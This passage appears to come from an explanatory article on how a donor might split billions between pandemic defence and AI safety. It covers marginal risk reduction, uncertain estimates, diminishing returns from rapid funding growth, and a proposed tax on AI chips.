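A donor with $3 billion should give $2 billion to pandemic defence and $1 billion to AI safety, which would lower the total risk by 0.055 points. Dividing the money in proportion to the size of the risks would give AI safety about $2.3 billion and lower the total by only about 0.042 points. A donor with $5 billion should give the extra $2 billion to AI safety, because the best pandemic projects would already be funded.

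Real donors have to guess these numbers. The evidence is better for some pandemic measures, because engineers can test whether a filter removes a virus. AI safety may have more neglected opportunities, but the results are harder to check. Some safety research also makes AI more useful and speeds up the race, as Nielsen argued about training chatbots on human feedback. Rapid growth in funding also makes the next dollar less effective if there aren't enough experienced researchers to spend it. Expected grants for 2026 are more than three times those for 2025, so an estimate based on what a dollar achieved in 2024 may already be out of date.

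Some of the most valuable steps may need little money. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a race that none of them can stop alone, and more research grants wouldn't change that. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI, which would make racing more expensive, and spending the revenue on safety research.
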